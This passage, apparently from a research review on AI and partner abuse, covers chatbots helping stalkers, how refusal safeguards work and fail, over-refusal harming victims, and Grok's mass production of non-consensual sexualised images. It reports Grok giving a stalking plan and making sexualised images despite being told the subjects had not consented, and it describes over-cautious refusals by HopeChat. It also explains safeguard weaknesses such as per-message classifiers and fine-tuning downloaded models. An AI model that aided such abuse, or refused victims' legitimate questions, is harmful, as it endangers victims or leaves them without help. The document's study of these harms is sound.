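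Anonymous accounts are a more serious concern. Suppose a woman uses a false name to ask for relationship advice on a forum. Her partner knows how many children she has, what they argued about on Sunday and how she writes. He only has to recognise her among the forum's users, so he doesn't need an AI agent to search the whole web for her identity. A chatbot could compare thousands of posts with what he knows. None of the experiments gave the AI such private knowledge, so their success rates may underestimate how often a partner would succeed.

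### A victim at a secret address

The address test returned a former home address for seven of the 33 people, so the databases can lag behind a move. That delay may protect a victim for a time, but the test doesn't show for how long, because the reporters did not record when each person had moved. The test also returned relatives' addresses, which could lead a former partner to a victim who is staying with family. The former partner probably knows where the victim's parents live, but may not know the address of a cousin who has offered a spare room.

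Photographs are probably the greater risk, because people keep taking them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot has a 2% chance of locating any one picture closely enough to help an abuser find the victim. If she and her friends post 50 pictures in a year, the probability that at least one reveals her location is about 64%, assuming the chances are independent. They would not really be independent, since several pictures may show the same street or blank wall. The abuser also couldn't tell a correct guess from a wrong one without checking it. But if several guesses were in the same town, he would know where to look, and he would recognise her car when he got there.

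Wrong answers can also cause harm. Grok often returned the address of someone with a similar name, and a stalker who trusted it could go to a stranger's home.

No published experiment seems to directly measure the risk to a victim in hiding. Researchers could do so with volunteers who had recently moved for ordinary reasons. They would give an AI agent what a former partner would know, such as old photographs, friends' names, hobbies and the previous address, and record how often it found the new address. They would then compare this with how often a person found it using the same information, a search engine and the same amount of time.

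## Safeguards in chatbots, and the victim who asks the same question

Chatbots from different companies can give opposite answers to the same stalking request because their developers made different choices at several stages. A stricter choice at any stage stops more abusers but also turns away more victims, who often ask about the same things.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Refusal usually starts with a written policy. OpenAI's policy, the Model Spec, ranks its rules. Nobody can override root-level rules, such as those protecting children, but users and businesses that build on the model can override lower-level ones. McGlynn and colleagues note that the rule against abusing and harassing people is at a lower level and has an exception for users who explicitly ask for it. OpenAI probably had comic insults in mind, but the researchers worry that roleplay could bring real abuse within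 the exception.

A policy has no effect until training builds it into the model. The model first learns from a huge amount of text, after developers may have filtered out some harmful material. Then people or other models rate its answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If the raters prefer a refusal when someone asks how to build a bomb, the model learns to refuse similar requests. The same training can also produce sycophancy, because the model learns from what the raters reward, even when that differs from the policy.

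Companies also give the model system instructions, which it receives before the user's first message. Changing these instructions can alter its behaviour without retraining. In the experiment on excuses for abuse, Lyu and colleagues added a short preamble to their prompts, saying that a European directive on violence against women applied and that supporting such abuse would count as harmful. All six systems then refused almost everything, including the four that had refused fewer than 1% of the same requests without the preamble. Those four could already refuse requests, but they hadn't treated an excuse for tracking a girlfriend as something to refuse.

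Every request in that experiment came from an imaginary abuser, so the experiment didn't measure how often the preamble would make a model refuse to help victims. A model given a warning about violence against women might be more likely to refuse any question about tracking, including a victim's.

Correcting a chatbot after it writes a harmful message does little to stop it from writing the message again. When the researchers told ChatGPT and Claude that a message they had just written was harmful, both agreed every time. But in new conversations the same day, both wrote almost all of their messages again. The correction was part of the earlier conversation and did not change the model, so a victim who persuades a chatbot that it was wrong does not protect the next person.

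The last safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check messages on their way in and replies on their way out. They are part of the product rather than the model, so another company that builds an app on the same model may use weaker classifiers or none, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. McGlynn and colleagues also note that classifiers mostly judge one message at a time. A stalker's questions about a woman's job, her gym and her usual train may each look ordinary, and the danger appears only when someone reads them together.

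### Two people, one question

A woman whose former partner keeps turning up wherever she goes may ask a chatbot how someone can track a phone, and a man who wants to know where his wife goes in the afternoon may ask the same question.

Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, found questions from both victims and apparent abusers on the Reddit forum r/Stalking. They collected 3,267 posts and used a language model to extract the questions. After removing those unrelated to technology, they had 2,797 from victims and 242, about 8% of the total, from people who seemed to have abusive intentions. This figure can't be used to estimate how many people who ask chatbots about phones are abusive, because people who post on a stalking forum are not typical of that group.

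Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot how a phone can be tracked, and 50 of them are abusive. The other 950 are victims, parents, students and people who have lost a phone. The chatbot's filter stops 80% of the abusers, or 40 people, and wrongly refuses 10% of everyone else, or 95 people.

| Invented example | Abusive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the question | 50 | 950 |
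| Refused | 40 | 95 |
| Got an answer | 10 | 855 |

The filter refuses 135 people, and 70% of those refusals are mistakes. It is fairly accurate with both groups, but non-abusers outnumber abusers 19 to 1. For most of the people refused to be abusers, the share of non-abusers it refuses would have to fall from 10% to about 4%.

The 40 refused abusers can also reword the question or open another chatbot. If half of them get an answer that way, the filter has stopped 20 people and produced 95 wrongful refusals. A refused victim can try again too, but she may have little time alone with her phone, and she may conclude that she did something wrong by asking.

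Refusal is easier to justify when someone asks for a named private person's new address. Fewer people have an innocent reason to ask, and the answer is far more useful to a stalker than general advice about tracking. If 300 of 1,000 such users were abusive (also an invented figure), the same filter would refuse 240 abusers and 70 others. Most of the 70 could manage without an answer, for instance by asking a mutual friend. The difficulty of telling victims from stalkers is therefore a good reason to answer general questions about tracking, but it does not justify giving out home addresses.

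More context helps to separate the two groups. When two of the forum researchers read whole posts, they agreed almost perfectly on whether the writer was a victim, and a classifier closely matched the human judgements on 100 other posts. But people posting for advice had little reason to disguise themselves. An abuser who knows that a chatbot helps victims can say he is one, as abusers in Bellini's studies readily did, and some abusers will believe that they are victims.

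Even an honest account leaves out some facts. Parental-control apps and stalkerware can do much the same things, and whether using one is abusive depends on who consented and who holds power over whom. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* that chatbots often treated parental-control apps as legitimate because app stores allow them.

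### Grok's published rules

xAI publishes the system instructions for Grok, so outsiders can compare its rules with its behaviour. According to McGlynn and colleagues, the safety section claims priority over every other instruction. It directs Grok to refuse requests that show "clear intent" to do certain prohibited things. It also directs Grok to "assume good intent", to avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence, and not to lecture users who ask something edgy.

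xAI's acceptable use policy bans spying, stalking and doxxing, but it is addressed to users. xAI does not publicly explain how Grok should recognise a request that would help someone do any of these. The company's terms make users responsible for what Grok produces. McGlynn and colleagues object that this treats every failure as misuse by a customer, even when the model has followed its own instructions.

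Futurism's undercover student, who wanted to run into a classmate, illustrates their point. Nothing in his request showed clear intent to harm her. xAI's summary of its refusal policy sets an even higher threshold, at activities that threaten "severe, imminent harm to others", and learning a woman's timetable poses no imminent threat. Grok therefore seems to have followed its rules when it gave him a detailed plan. The rules are a weaker explanation for its plan for stalking a former partner, since a request that mentions stalking is some reason for suspicion.

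Assuming good intent is a reasonable starting point for most questions. It would be right for 950 of the 1,000 people in the first example, and a victim who asks about spyware doesn't need a lecture on privacy law. But Grok's rules wrongly apply the same standard to a question about how trackers work and a request for one woman's movements. A better rule would also depend on what the answer would let someone do. McGlynn and colleagues similarly recommend a model that weighs the likely consequences of a request and the relationship behind it, but they don't estimate how many victims it would refuse.

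xAI's published tests have the same blind spot. Its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety results, says that the harmful test requests demonstrated clear intent. As well as showing no sign of a stalking test, it therefore reveals little about how Grok handles any request whose purpose is unclear. xAI acknowledges in the same document that a model sees too little context to tell malice from curiosity in many cases.

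McGlynn and colleagues say that model cards generally concentrate on catastrophic risks, cyberattacks and political bias. They finished their work in March 2026, and developers have released new models since. They want companies to publish refusal rates for stalking and doxxing requests, including requests that are subtle or escalate slowly. Companies could easily inflate a refusal rate, because a model that refused every question about tracking would score 100%, so they would also need to publish how often the model refused victims' requests.

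How companies divide the work may help explain the gap. Stalking involves harassment, privacy, adult content and sometimes child safety, and each may have its own policy team. A technology worker told McGlynn and colleagues that someone responsible for an issue that spans several teams typically has to argue against four specialists, each committed to a different problem.

### What chatbots tell victims

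A chatbot's answer to a victim isn't necessarily safe. Prakash and colleagues put 193 questions from research interviews, Reddit and Quora to four chatbots. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are general-purpose models, while Ruth and Aimee are specialist tools for victims of partner violence. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. The researchers told the general-purpose models in a prompt that the user was a victim and that her safety came first.

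Two researchers then judged 268 answers to questions that a victim might ask, with 139 answers from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the others. They rated 86% of the answers as inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 81%. Of the answers, 60% lacked a critical safety warning.

The second finding, that the chatbots left out safety warnings, is more serious. An answer could count as incomplete for omitting one useful step, and most answers were at least partly complete, but a missing warning can put someone in danger. Changing a password is good advice after an ordinary hack, but a partner who has been reading the account will notice that he is locked out, and he may delete evidence or become violent. The chatbots failed 80 times to mention the risk of escalation and 88 times to warn the victim against alerting the abuser before she had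 saved evidence.

Some of the advice was wrong. In 21 cases the chatbots recommended a VPN against spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment. A VPN hides a user's internet address but stops none of these. Five answers suggested jamming or faking GPS signals, although jamming is illegal in the US.

The specialist tools did no better than the general-purpose ones. All four chatbots also gave some help when the questions seemed to come from abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of those questions. That share seems to be based on only six questions per tool, so it is only a rough estimate. This result is unsurprising because a tool built for victims presumably treats every user as a victim. The prompt given to GPT-4o and Claude also introduced the user as a victim, even for the abusers' questions.

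The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced technology-facilitated abuse how confident they would feel about following the advice. Their confidence was not a reliable guide to whether an answer was safe. They gave Aimee the highest average score, slightly ahead of Claude and GPT-4o, although the experts had judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the worst result of the four. Answers the experts considered perfect inspired no more confidence than the rest, but there were only 22 of them.

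Many participants noticed the danger of retaliation, which came up 72 times in their comments. One said it would be hard to get her own phone plan when her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why she needed one. Many people found Ruth's answers too long, and one answer was 692 words, which is a lot to read in secret.

These models are old, and the researchers asked each question once, with no follow-up. Tabassum and colleagues tested newer ones in September 2025, putting 50 of the forum questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and HopeChat, another chatbot for victims. They compared the answers with webpages from Google searches and with the replies the original posters had received on Reddit.

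| Source of advice | Number checked | Fully supported by expert guidance | Damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webpages found through Google | 236 | 7.8% | 17.3% |
| Reddit threads | 30 | 0% | 13.3% |
| Five chatbots | 250 | 16.8% | 19.6% |

Advice was "damaging" if it could increase danger or destroy evidence. One webpage advised deleting a harasser's voicemails. Claude, GPT and Ruth each suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without addressing the possible consequences of renewed contact.

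The three rates are not strictly comparable, because the researchers discarded irrelevant webpages and threads before this check but kept every chatbot answer. The Reddit figure also represents only four threads. Still, the table provides no evidence that a victim refused by a chatbot will find safer advice by searching the web. A developer who regards refusal as the cautious choice overlooks the harm that might follow from it.

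The chatbots' advice was also easier to follow, which makes it more useful, but also more dangerous if it is bad. The three general-purpose models gave concrete steps for 46% to 88% of the questions, whereas only 11% of relevant webpages did so.

The 19.6% is much lower than the 60% in the earlier study, but it doesn't show that chatbots had improved, because Tabassum and colleagues counted harmful recommendations while Prakash and colleagues counted missing warnings.

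HopeChat was excessively cautious. It declined questions about stalking and harassment that did not explicitly mention domestic violence, and more than half of its answers contained no real technical guidance. It seemed to make fewer unsafe recommendations, partly because it recommended so little. It would not have helped a woman stalked by a colleague, or one who did not yet think of her former boyfriend's behaviour as domestic abuse.

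A general-purpose chatbot can also discourage a victim without refusing to answer. Claude replied to a question about hidden cameras and trackers by suggesting, before it said anything about safety, that feeling watched might reflect a mental-health condition. This could well deter a victim whose partner has been telling her that she imagines things.

### When the victim asks for something harmful

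A victim's request can also serve the abuser. In their test of coercive control across languages, Lyu and colleagues wrote a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location at all times. She has refused, he is upset, and she wants help with a letter that apologises, accepts all the blame and promises to share her location. The researchers sent versions of the message to seven systems in nine languages in June and July 2026 and collected 3,528 replies.

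GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter in any language. The other five models declined to write it in 70% of their English replies but only 20% of their Chinese ones.

| System | Declined in English | Declined in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 96% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 2% |
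| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 66% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 0% |

A shortage of training text doesn't explain the pattern, because there is a vast amount of Chinese text, and chatbots did about as well in Catalan, a much smaller language, as in English. Whatever the cause, most tests of this kind have been in English, and a good result in English doesn't guarantee a good response to a woman who writes in Chinese or Hindi.

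Refusals also depended on the reason the boyfriend gave. The five weaker systems refused in 67% of cases when he said he wanted to protect her, compared with 45% both when he spoke only of love and when he said a former girlfriend had cheated on him. The systems seem to have treated protectiveness as a warning sign, but not his claim to have been cheated on.

Lyu and colleagues also scored whether each reply called the boyfriend's behaviour controlling, told the woman she was not to blame and treated the decision as hers. These scores often did not match the refusal results. Llama declined in 82% of its replies but averaged only 0.76 out of 3 for this support. Gemini averaged 2.36, yet it wrote a letter agreeing to the tracking 88% of the time. In one reply it explained that the boyfriend's argument was manipulation and then drafted a letter giving in to it. A test that counted only refusals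 would rank Llama far above Gemini, although Gemini's replies gave the woman more help in understanding her situation.

Declining may not always be right here. A woman who expects her boyfriend to be furious tonight may have decided that apologizing is safest, and she knows him better than the chatbot does. The researchers argue that an advocate would help her think the request through and leave the decision to her. But their scoring counts any letter that commits her to sharing her location as a failure to protect her, even if she has thought it through. They used a single scripted story and did not consult victims, who might have judged some of the letters differently.

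### Sending people to a helpline

A chatbot that is unsure what to say can give the user a helpline number, but this moves the work of sorting callers to a charity. Emma Pickering of Refuge told McGlynn and colleagues in January 2026 that chatbots had begun to direct more people to services such as hers without working out which service each person needed. As a result, Refuge's helpline had seen a considerable increase in contacts, many from people for whom it was not suitable. Staff still had to assess these people and find them other help.

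Pickering gave no figures, but the first invented example shows how the problem can arise. Suppose the chatbot adds a domestic abuse helpline's number to each of its 135 refusals, and 300 of the 950 people who are not abusive are victims. The filter refuses 10% of those victims, so 30 of the 135 people given the number are victims and 40 are abusers. The other 65 are people like the parents and the man who lost his phone. Not all of them would call, but the helpline would have to deal with those who did.

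Tabassum and colleagues, by contrast, found that the five chatbots rarely referred anyone to specialist support. The resources they did offer were often educational pages rather than hotlines, shelters or legal services. Both accounts could be true. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users, according to McGlynn and colleagues, so even if very few conversations included a referral, the total could still overwhelm a charity. The chatbots may also have changed between September and January, or behave differently for British users.

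Signposting could also complicate Refuge's statistics. If some of these callers reach its technology team, chatbots will raise the referral figures by recommending the charity, whether or not more abusers are using chatbots.

A good referral also requires a suitable service to send people to. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three US clinics that specialise in technology-facilitated abuse, in New York, Seattle and Madison. For most American victims, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a general helpline, a search engine or a friend.

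### Answering without helping the abuser

A chatbot could instead answer the question as if a victim had asked it. If someone asked how a phone can be tracked, it would explain how to check their own phone and accounts, what evidence to keep and what might provoke the person tracking them. It would not explain how to set up tracking on someone else's phone. In the first example, this would give victims among the 950 something useful and the 50 abusers much less than they wanted.

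Abusers would still learn something from advice meant for victims. Pickering said that telling a victim what a stalker might be planning is "almost like still giving tips". General advice probably helps abusers little, because it is already public, but advice helps them more as it becomes more specific to one household or device. A chatbot could limit the harm by giving everyone general protective advice and leaving detailed safety plans to trained staff, if a victim can reach any.

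Tabassum and colleagues recommend suggesting low-risk, reversible actions first, and explaining the possible consequences before suggesting anything that an abuser would notice. A victim might first use a library computer to contact an advocate while continuing to use her own phone as normal. She would reset the phone, remove a tracker or block the abuser only after saving evidence and thinking about how he would react.

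Better prompts might help. With the safety-centred prompt, the general-purpose models did about as well as Ruth and Aimee. Prakash and colleagues suggest that support organisations could share the prompt with victims, along with a warning about the chatbots' limitations. The prompt is free to use, but most of the answers were still flawed, and it didn't reliably stop the models from answering abusers.

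Lyu and colleagues cite an audit in which 16 of 36 chatbots for domestic violence had no privacy policy. A victim who uses any chatbot may also leave a record of the conversation on a phone that her partner checks, and it would be especially dangerous for him to find a detailed safety plan there.

There is even less evidence on what a chatbot should tell an abuser. A flat refusal ends the conversation, whereas questioning his reasons might make him think, or might only teach him to word the request more carefully. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026), a review of the research, found that work on AI in this field, like the field's services, focuses more on crises than on preventing violence. It recommends research into whether chatbots could teach people about healthy relationships and support early intervention.

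None of these studies shows that refusals, safety-planning answers or referrals reduce harm. Prakash and colleagues measured the quality of advice and people's confidence in it. Tabassum and colleagues say that they measured content, not what victims did with it or what happened to them afterwards. Both Lyu studies scored what the systems wrote. A chatbot could do well on all of these measures and leave victims no safer, for example if they were too frightened to follow its advice.

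Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to get. AI companies could check their records to see whether people who are refused help with tracking give up, reword the request or move on to something worse. They could also give similar users either a refusal or a protective answer and compare what the two groups ask next. This comparison would show whether a safeguard changes how people use the chatbot, but not whether it changes what they do outside it.

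Finding out whether victims are safer is harder. Researchers could work with a helpline whose callers already use chatbots, give some callers an improved version, and ask all of them a few months later about contact from the abuser, lost evidence and violence. The researchers would need a safe way to reach each person and a trained advocate to step in when the advice was bad. They would also need a large group, because serious violence may be so rare over a few months that a small trial would miss even a substantial difference.

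## Restricting image and voice generators

Few people have an innocent reason to ask an image generator to undress a photograph of someone else, so refusing these requests mostly avoids the problem chatbots have of telling victims from abusers. The harder problem is that a refused user can go to another generator, and some generators run on the user's own computer, without a company that could refuse the request.

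### Where a generator can be restricted

A developer can leave sexual images out of the training data so that the model is bad at making them. The developer can also check each request, including any photograph the user uploads, and check the finished picture before releasing it. Web hosts, app stores, advertisers and payment firms can refuse to do business with the service.

Filtering training data can remove a model's ability to generate nudity, but it can't protect a particular woman by excluding her images, because current tools can work from a single photograph that the user supplies.

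Most of these restrictions fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. As with chatbots, anyone with a copy can run the model without the filters on requests and outputs. The effects of filtering the training data remain in the weights, but users can undo them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own images. Many do this with an adapter, a small add-on file. As few as 20 photographs are enough to make an adapter that reproduces a person's likeness, and most partners have far more.

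Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan between January and March 2026. They attributed 66.5% of the videos to one family of downloadable models, whose developers had said they filtered inappropriate material out of the training data. Downloadable models also dominated the images. These attributions are approximate because they come from software that estimates which model made each file.

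Running a model at home still takes some skill and a suitable graphics card, and generating video takes about three times as much graphics memory as generating images. One of the perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed had found a website and uploaded a picture. Restricting easy-to-use tools could stop someone like him, even if it doesn't stop people who can run a model at home.

### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

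xAI added an image generator to Grok in 2025, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. According to Fortune (2026), the trouble grew in late December, when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted on X.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making and spreading a fake nude used to take several steps. The user had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a one-sentence request, and Grok would post the altered version in the same thread. A former partner could use this to put a fake in front of the victim's own followers.

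On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Grok's X account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The paper estimates that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

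The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated the total at just over three million, including about 23,000 images of children. Its count covered two more days, included men and children as well as women, and treated any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The group extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a sample of 20,000. Neither estimate shows who made the requests or whether the people pictured had agreed, and some users presumably altered pictures of themselves.

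Nudification sites and downloadable models were available throughout those weeks, so a new technical ability can't explain the surge. Grok was visible to millions of people and needed only a one-sentence prompt, and its owner encouraged its use. Many of its users had probably never looked for a specialist tool. This is the best reason to think that restricting a mainstream generator can prevent some abuse even though alternatives exist.

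X tightened its rules twice. On 8 January it limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying users, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis, but it still made somewhat less revealing pictures. Neither change covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could continue making images in private.

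Reuters tested the Grok chatbot just after the second change and again at the end of January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, saying that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round (82%) and 29 of 43 in the second (67%). With so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time, so refusal was clearly feasible.

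Unlike the undercover student who asked Grok about a classmate, the Reuters reporters did not hide their purpose. In 31 of the 45 first-round requests that succeeded, they had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the pictures would be used to degrade someone. One reporter said that a colleague had been abused as a child, and Grok still made the images. An abuser who didn't mention consent would presumably have obtained images even more easily.

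Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok was still producing sexualised images of real people in public on X. Between 19 February and 27 March, they analysed 50,041 conversations in which Grok had generated an image. In 1,526 (3.05%), a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. The figure falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users said the picture was of themselves.

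The 41% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show how much the rules reduced the problem. Conger and colleagues counted every image of a woman that looked sexualised, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people that a human reviewer had confirmed. Fontana and colleagues also have no figures from before the new rules, and they had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, some possibly because X had removed them as abusive. But Reuters also found that the public flood of images had ended, and the two newspapers' accounts make a large fall in volume fairly certain.

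The remaining cases came from 839 users. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of these cases, so X could have noticeably reduced the number by suspending those accounts, at least until their owners opened new ones. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the people targeted, but that figure is unreliable because the software that assigned people to categories such as "celebrity" and "private individual" was right only 52% of the time in a check. The study also has no category for partners.

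Later reports cover both the public and private routes. NBC News found dozens of such images publicly shared on X over a month in the spring, according to NewsX. X's safety account responded in April that X strictly prohibited explicit deepfakes made without consent. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) described explicit images and videos on Grok's website. They became unavailable after the magazine asked about them. Nurse and Sugiura note that the safeguards seem to apply only to some countries and some users. Grok may have changed since then.

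X restricted Grok's image generation more tightly in public threads than in the Grok app, but the app matters more for victims of partner abuse because an abusive partner doesn't need to post images publicly. The woman whose former partner made fake images as she was leaving him received them privately. Someone like him could have made such images in the app in late January and sent them by text message, and a study of public posts on X would not have found them.

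### The nudification market

Nobody has a complete count of nudification services. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites the publication Indicator's audit of 85 websites. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) found people promoting 54 commercial apps on six Reddit forums between June and November 2025. They also cite investigations that found more than 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores. The same service may appear in all three counts.

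Some apps charge as little as $0.06 per image, so price is hardly a barrier. Figures on traffic are much vaguer. Medeiros and colleagues say these tools have reached millions of users, but they measured posts about the apps, not visits or purchases.

Download figures for image models are easy to misread. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 models advertised for purposes that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, and the most popular had 19 million downloads. Most of these models produce general sexual content, often of fictional characters. Only 935 (4%) were advertised for imitating real people.

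Much of the advertising comes from customers. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned a nudification app, one of which contained the word "consent". Two-thirds of them contained a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits. One post attracted more than 380 replies with such links. Promoters posted them only 2.4 times on average, so banning the busiest accounts would probably achieve less on Reddit than on Grok.

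Some promotional posts openly refer to people the customer knows. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post asking whether readers had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes. Marsh works for the research group AlgorithmWatch, which says X blocked its research into the problem.

The clearest link to partners comes from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which examined a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied. Of these posts, 86.1% asked for sexualised deepfakes, and the posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the finished images and videos showed people who weren't celebrities, although their software misclassified about one person in eight in a test.

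Neither study could verify an anonymous poster's claim that a woman was his girlfriend, or find out whether he was also following her or reading her messages. But the posts do show how people describe their targets when they ask for an image, which website audits and download counts don't.

Asking strangers for an image doesn't always work. On a different 4chan board, Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images (0.4%) received one in reply, though they relied on text and reply links and may have missed some images. A man with no technical skill would probably still do better with a commercial app, so the companies that carry those apps are important to restricting access.

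### When hosts and other companies withdraw

Nudification sites depend on a few large companies. Of the 85 sites in Indicator's audit, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and 53 let customers log in with a Google account. Any of these companies could disrupt dozens of sites at once by withdrawing its services.

One such decision closed MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexualised deepfakes, in May 2025. It had more than 650,000 users. The site announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn, but the provider's identity is not public.

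Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared activity on three other sites before and after the closure. They estimated how many posts each section containing deepfakes would have received without the closure, using other pornographic sections on the same site that had followed a similar trend. The table gives the average weekly difference between the actual number of posts and this estimate.

| Section | Difference in posts per week | Stands out from chance? |
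|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | Yes |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Weakly |

They conclude that activity mostly moved elsewhere. Activity on these sites shows no sign of an overall fall, but migration from MrDeepFakes can't explain most of the increase. By their figures, that site had received fewer than 50,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times as many a week.

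The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week before the closure, and the study can't separate the effects of the two events. Posts on Site A had already begun to exceed the estimate in March. AI tools were also improving, which would have increased posts in the AI sections but not in most of the sections used for comparison. The closure may therefore have prevented some abuse, but faster growth elsewhere could have hidden that effect.

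A second before-and-after comparison comes from Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, a 2025 study, had found that 33,804 of 221,304 Civitai items were adapters for imitating real people. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and banned models of real people altogether in May.

Wang and colleagues found that users responded almost immediately to the April change. Of the harmful models created that month and listed on an archive with no published content rules, 79% arrived from Civitai the day after the change. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These figures cover all prohibited or restricted content, so we can't tell from them whether models of real people became rarer.

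Many models have remained available after their removal from a hosting site. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the sexual models 4chan users shared through one archive had disappeared at least once from the site that first published them but were still available. In a much broader collection, Wang and colleagues found that 12% of models were banned but still available. Even if every host removed a model today, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

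Civitai's ban did inconvenience some people. In July 2025 a forum user complained that people had since been making private models of celebrities, some of which were hard to find. Medeiros and colleagues also recorded a brief rise in forum discussion of models and other tools that July and August, which they interpret as possible displacement. The connection is uncertain because the rise came two months after the ban.

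A ban on models of named people mainly protects celebrities. Of the sexual adapters for particular people that Cui and colleagues found, 98.6% imitated famous women. To target his partner, an abuser needs a general tool and either one photograph of her or enough photographs to make an adapter that he never uploads.

One commercial app provides a smaller before-and-after comparison. In October 2025 it changed its terms so that it could end its rewards scheme and cancel customers' credits. Mentions of the app on Reddit then fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Rewards evidently drove much of the promotion. But some users moved to other apps, and the study didn't measure how many images users made.

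The evidence on payment firms and app stores is weaker still. In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general asked companies including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal to stop serving sellers of these tools, but their request is not evidence that refusing service works. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which sites that lost payment services or advertising found replacements, including cryptocurrency. None of these studies counted customers before and after a store removed an app or a card company refused a payment. Having to buy cryptocurrency first might deter someone acting in anger, but nobody has measured how often it does.

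Pushing abusers off commercial services could also make them harder to identify. Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traces of Abuse* that a real intimate video may show the couple's bedroom or the abuser's tattoo, whereas anyone with a photograph of the victim could have made a fake. A commercial service may keep payment records, uploaded photographs and IP addresses. If the abuser runs a model at home, the police may have to suspect him already and search his computer. This argument is based on four scenarios, not a count of investigations. The drawback is worth considering, but it hardly justifies leaving nudification apps online.

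### Consent checks for voice cloning

A voice-cloning service can ask the speaker to prove consent, for instance by reading a new sentence aloud while software compares the voice with the recording to be cloned. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech generator that requires this for its "professional" clones. For instant clones, users only have to state that they have the speaker's consent, and the paper acknowledges that there is no other safeguard against misuse. The generator also doesn't yet add a watermark, a hidden signal that would help others recognise the audio as synthetic.

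*HeyGen Voice* (2026) states that the company's platform requires verified consent from the person whose voice a customer clones, and lets that person ask that the voice be removed. By contrast, *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which used three commercial services in its experiments, describes cloning through such services as requiring only an audio recording.

The two developers' accounts are company statements about their own products. *E2E-VGuard* did use outside services, but to test a different defence rather than consent checks. Researchers could run a proper test of those checks simply by taking recordings from volunteers, trying to clone each voice without the volunteer's help, and publishing how many services allowed it.

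A consent checkbox would not stop an abusive partner, who can lie and probably has years of the victim's voice messages to upload. Requiring the person whose voice is being cloned to read a sentence live should protect her much better after a separation, because he would need her to take part. While they live together, he may be able to pressure or trick her into reading it. As with images, a commercial service's checks have no effect on someone who runs a voice model on his own computer.

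*E2E-VGuard* protects the recording instead of the service, making small changes to the audio so that a generator learns the wrong voice. On the three commercial services, the average similarity between the clone and the real speaker fell from 0.689 to 0.203. This could help someone about to publish a podcast, but it can't protect the voice messages a victim sent during the relationship, because her former partner already has the originals.

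None of the prosecutions described earlier involved a cloned voice, and Refuge's warning about bank security checks was not based on a client's case. Voice cloning by partners and stalkers may still be rare. It may also go unnoticed, because a bank or relative who believed the voice would have no reason to report it.

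## Detection, police referral and removal of content by platforms

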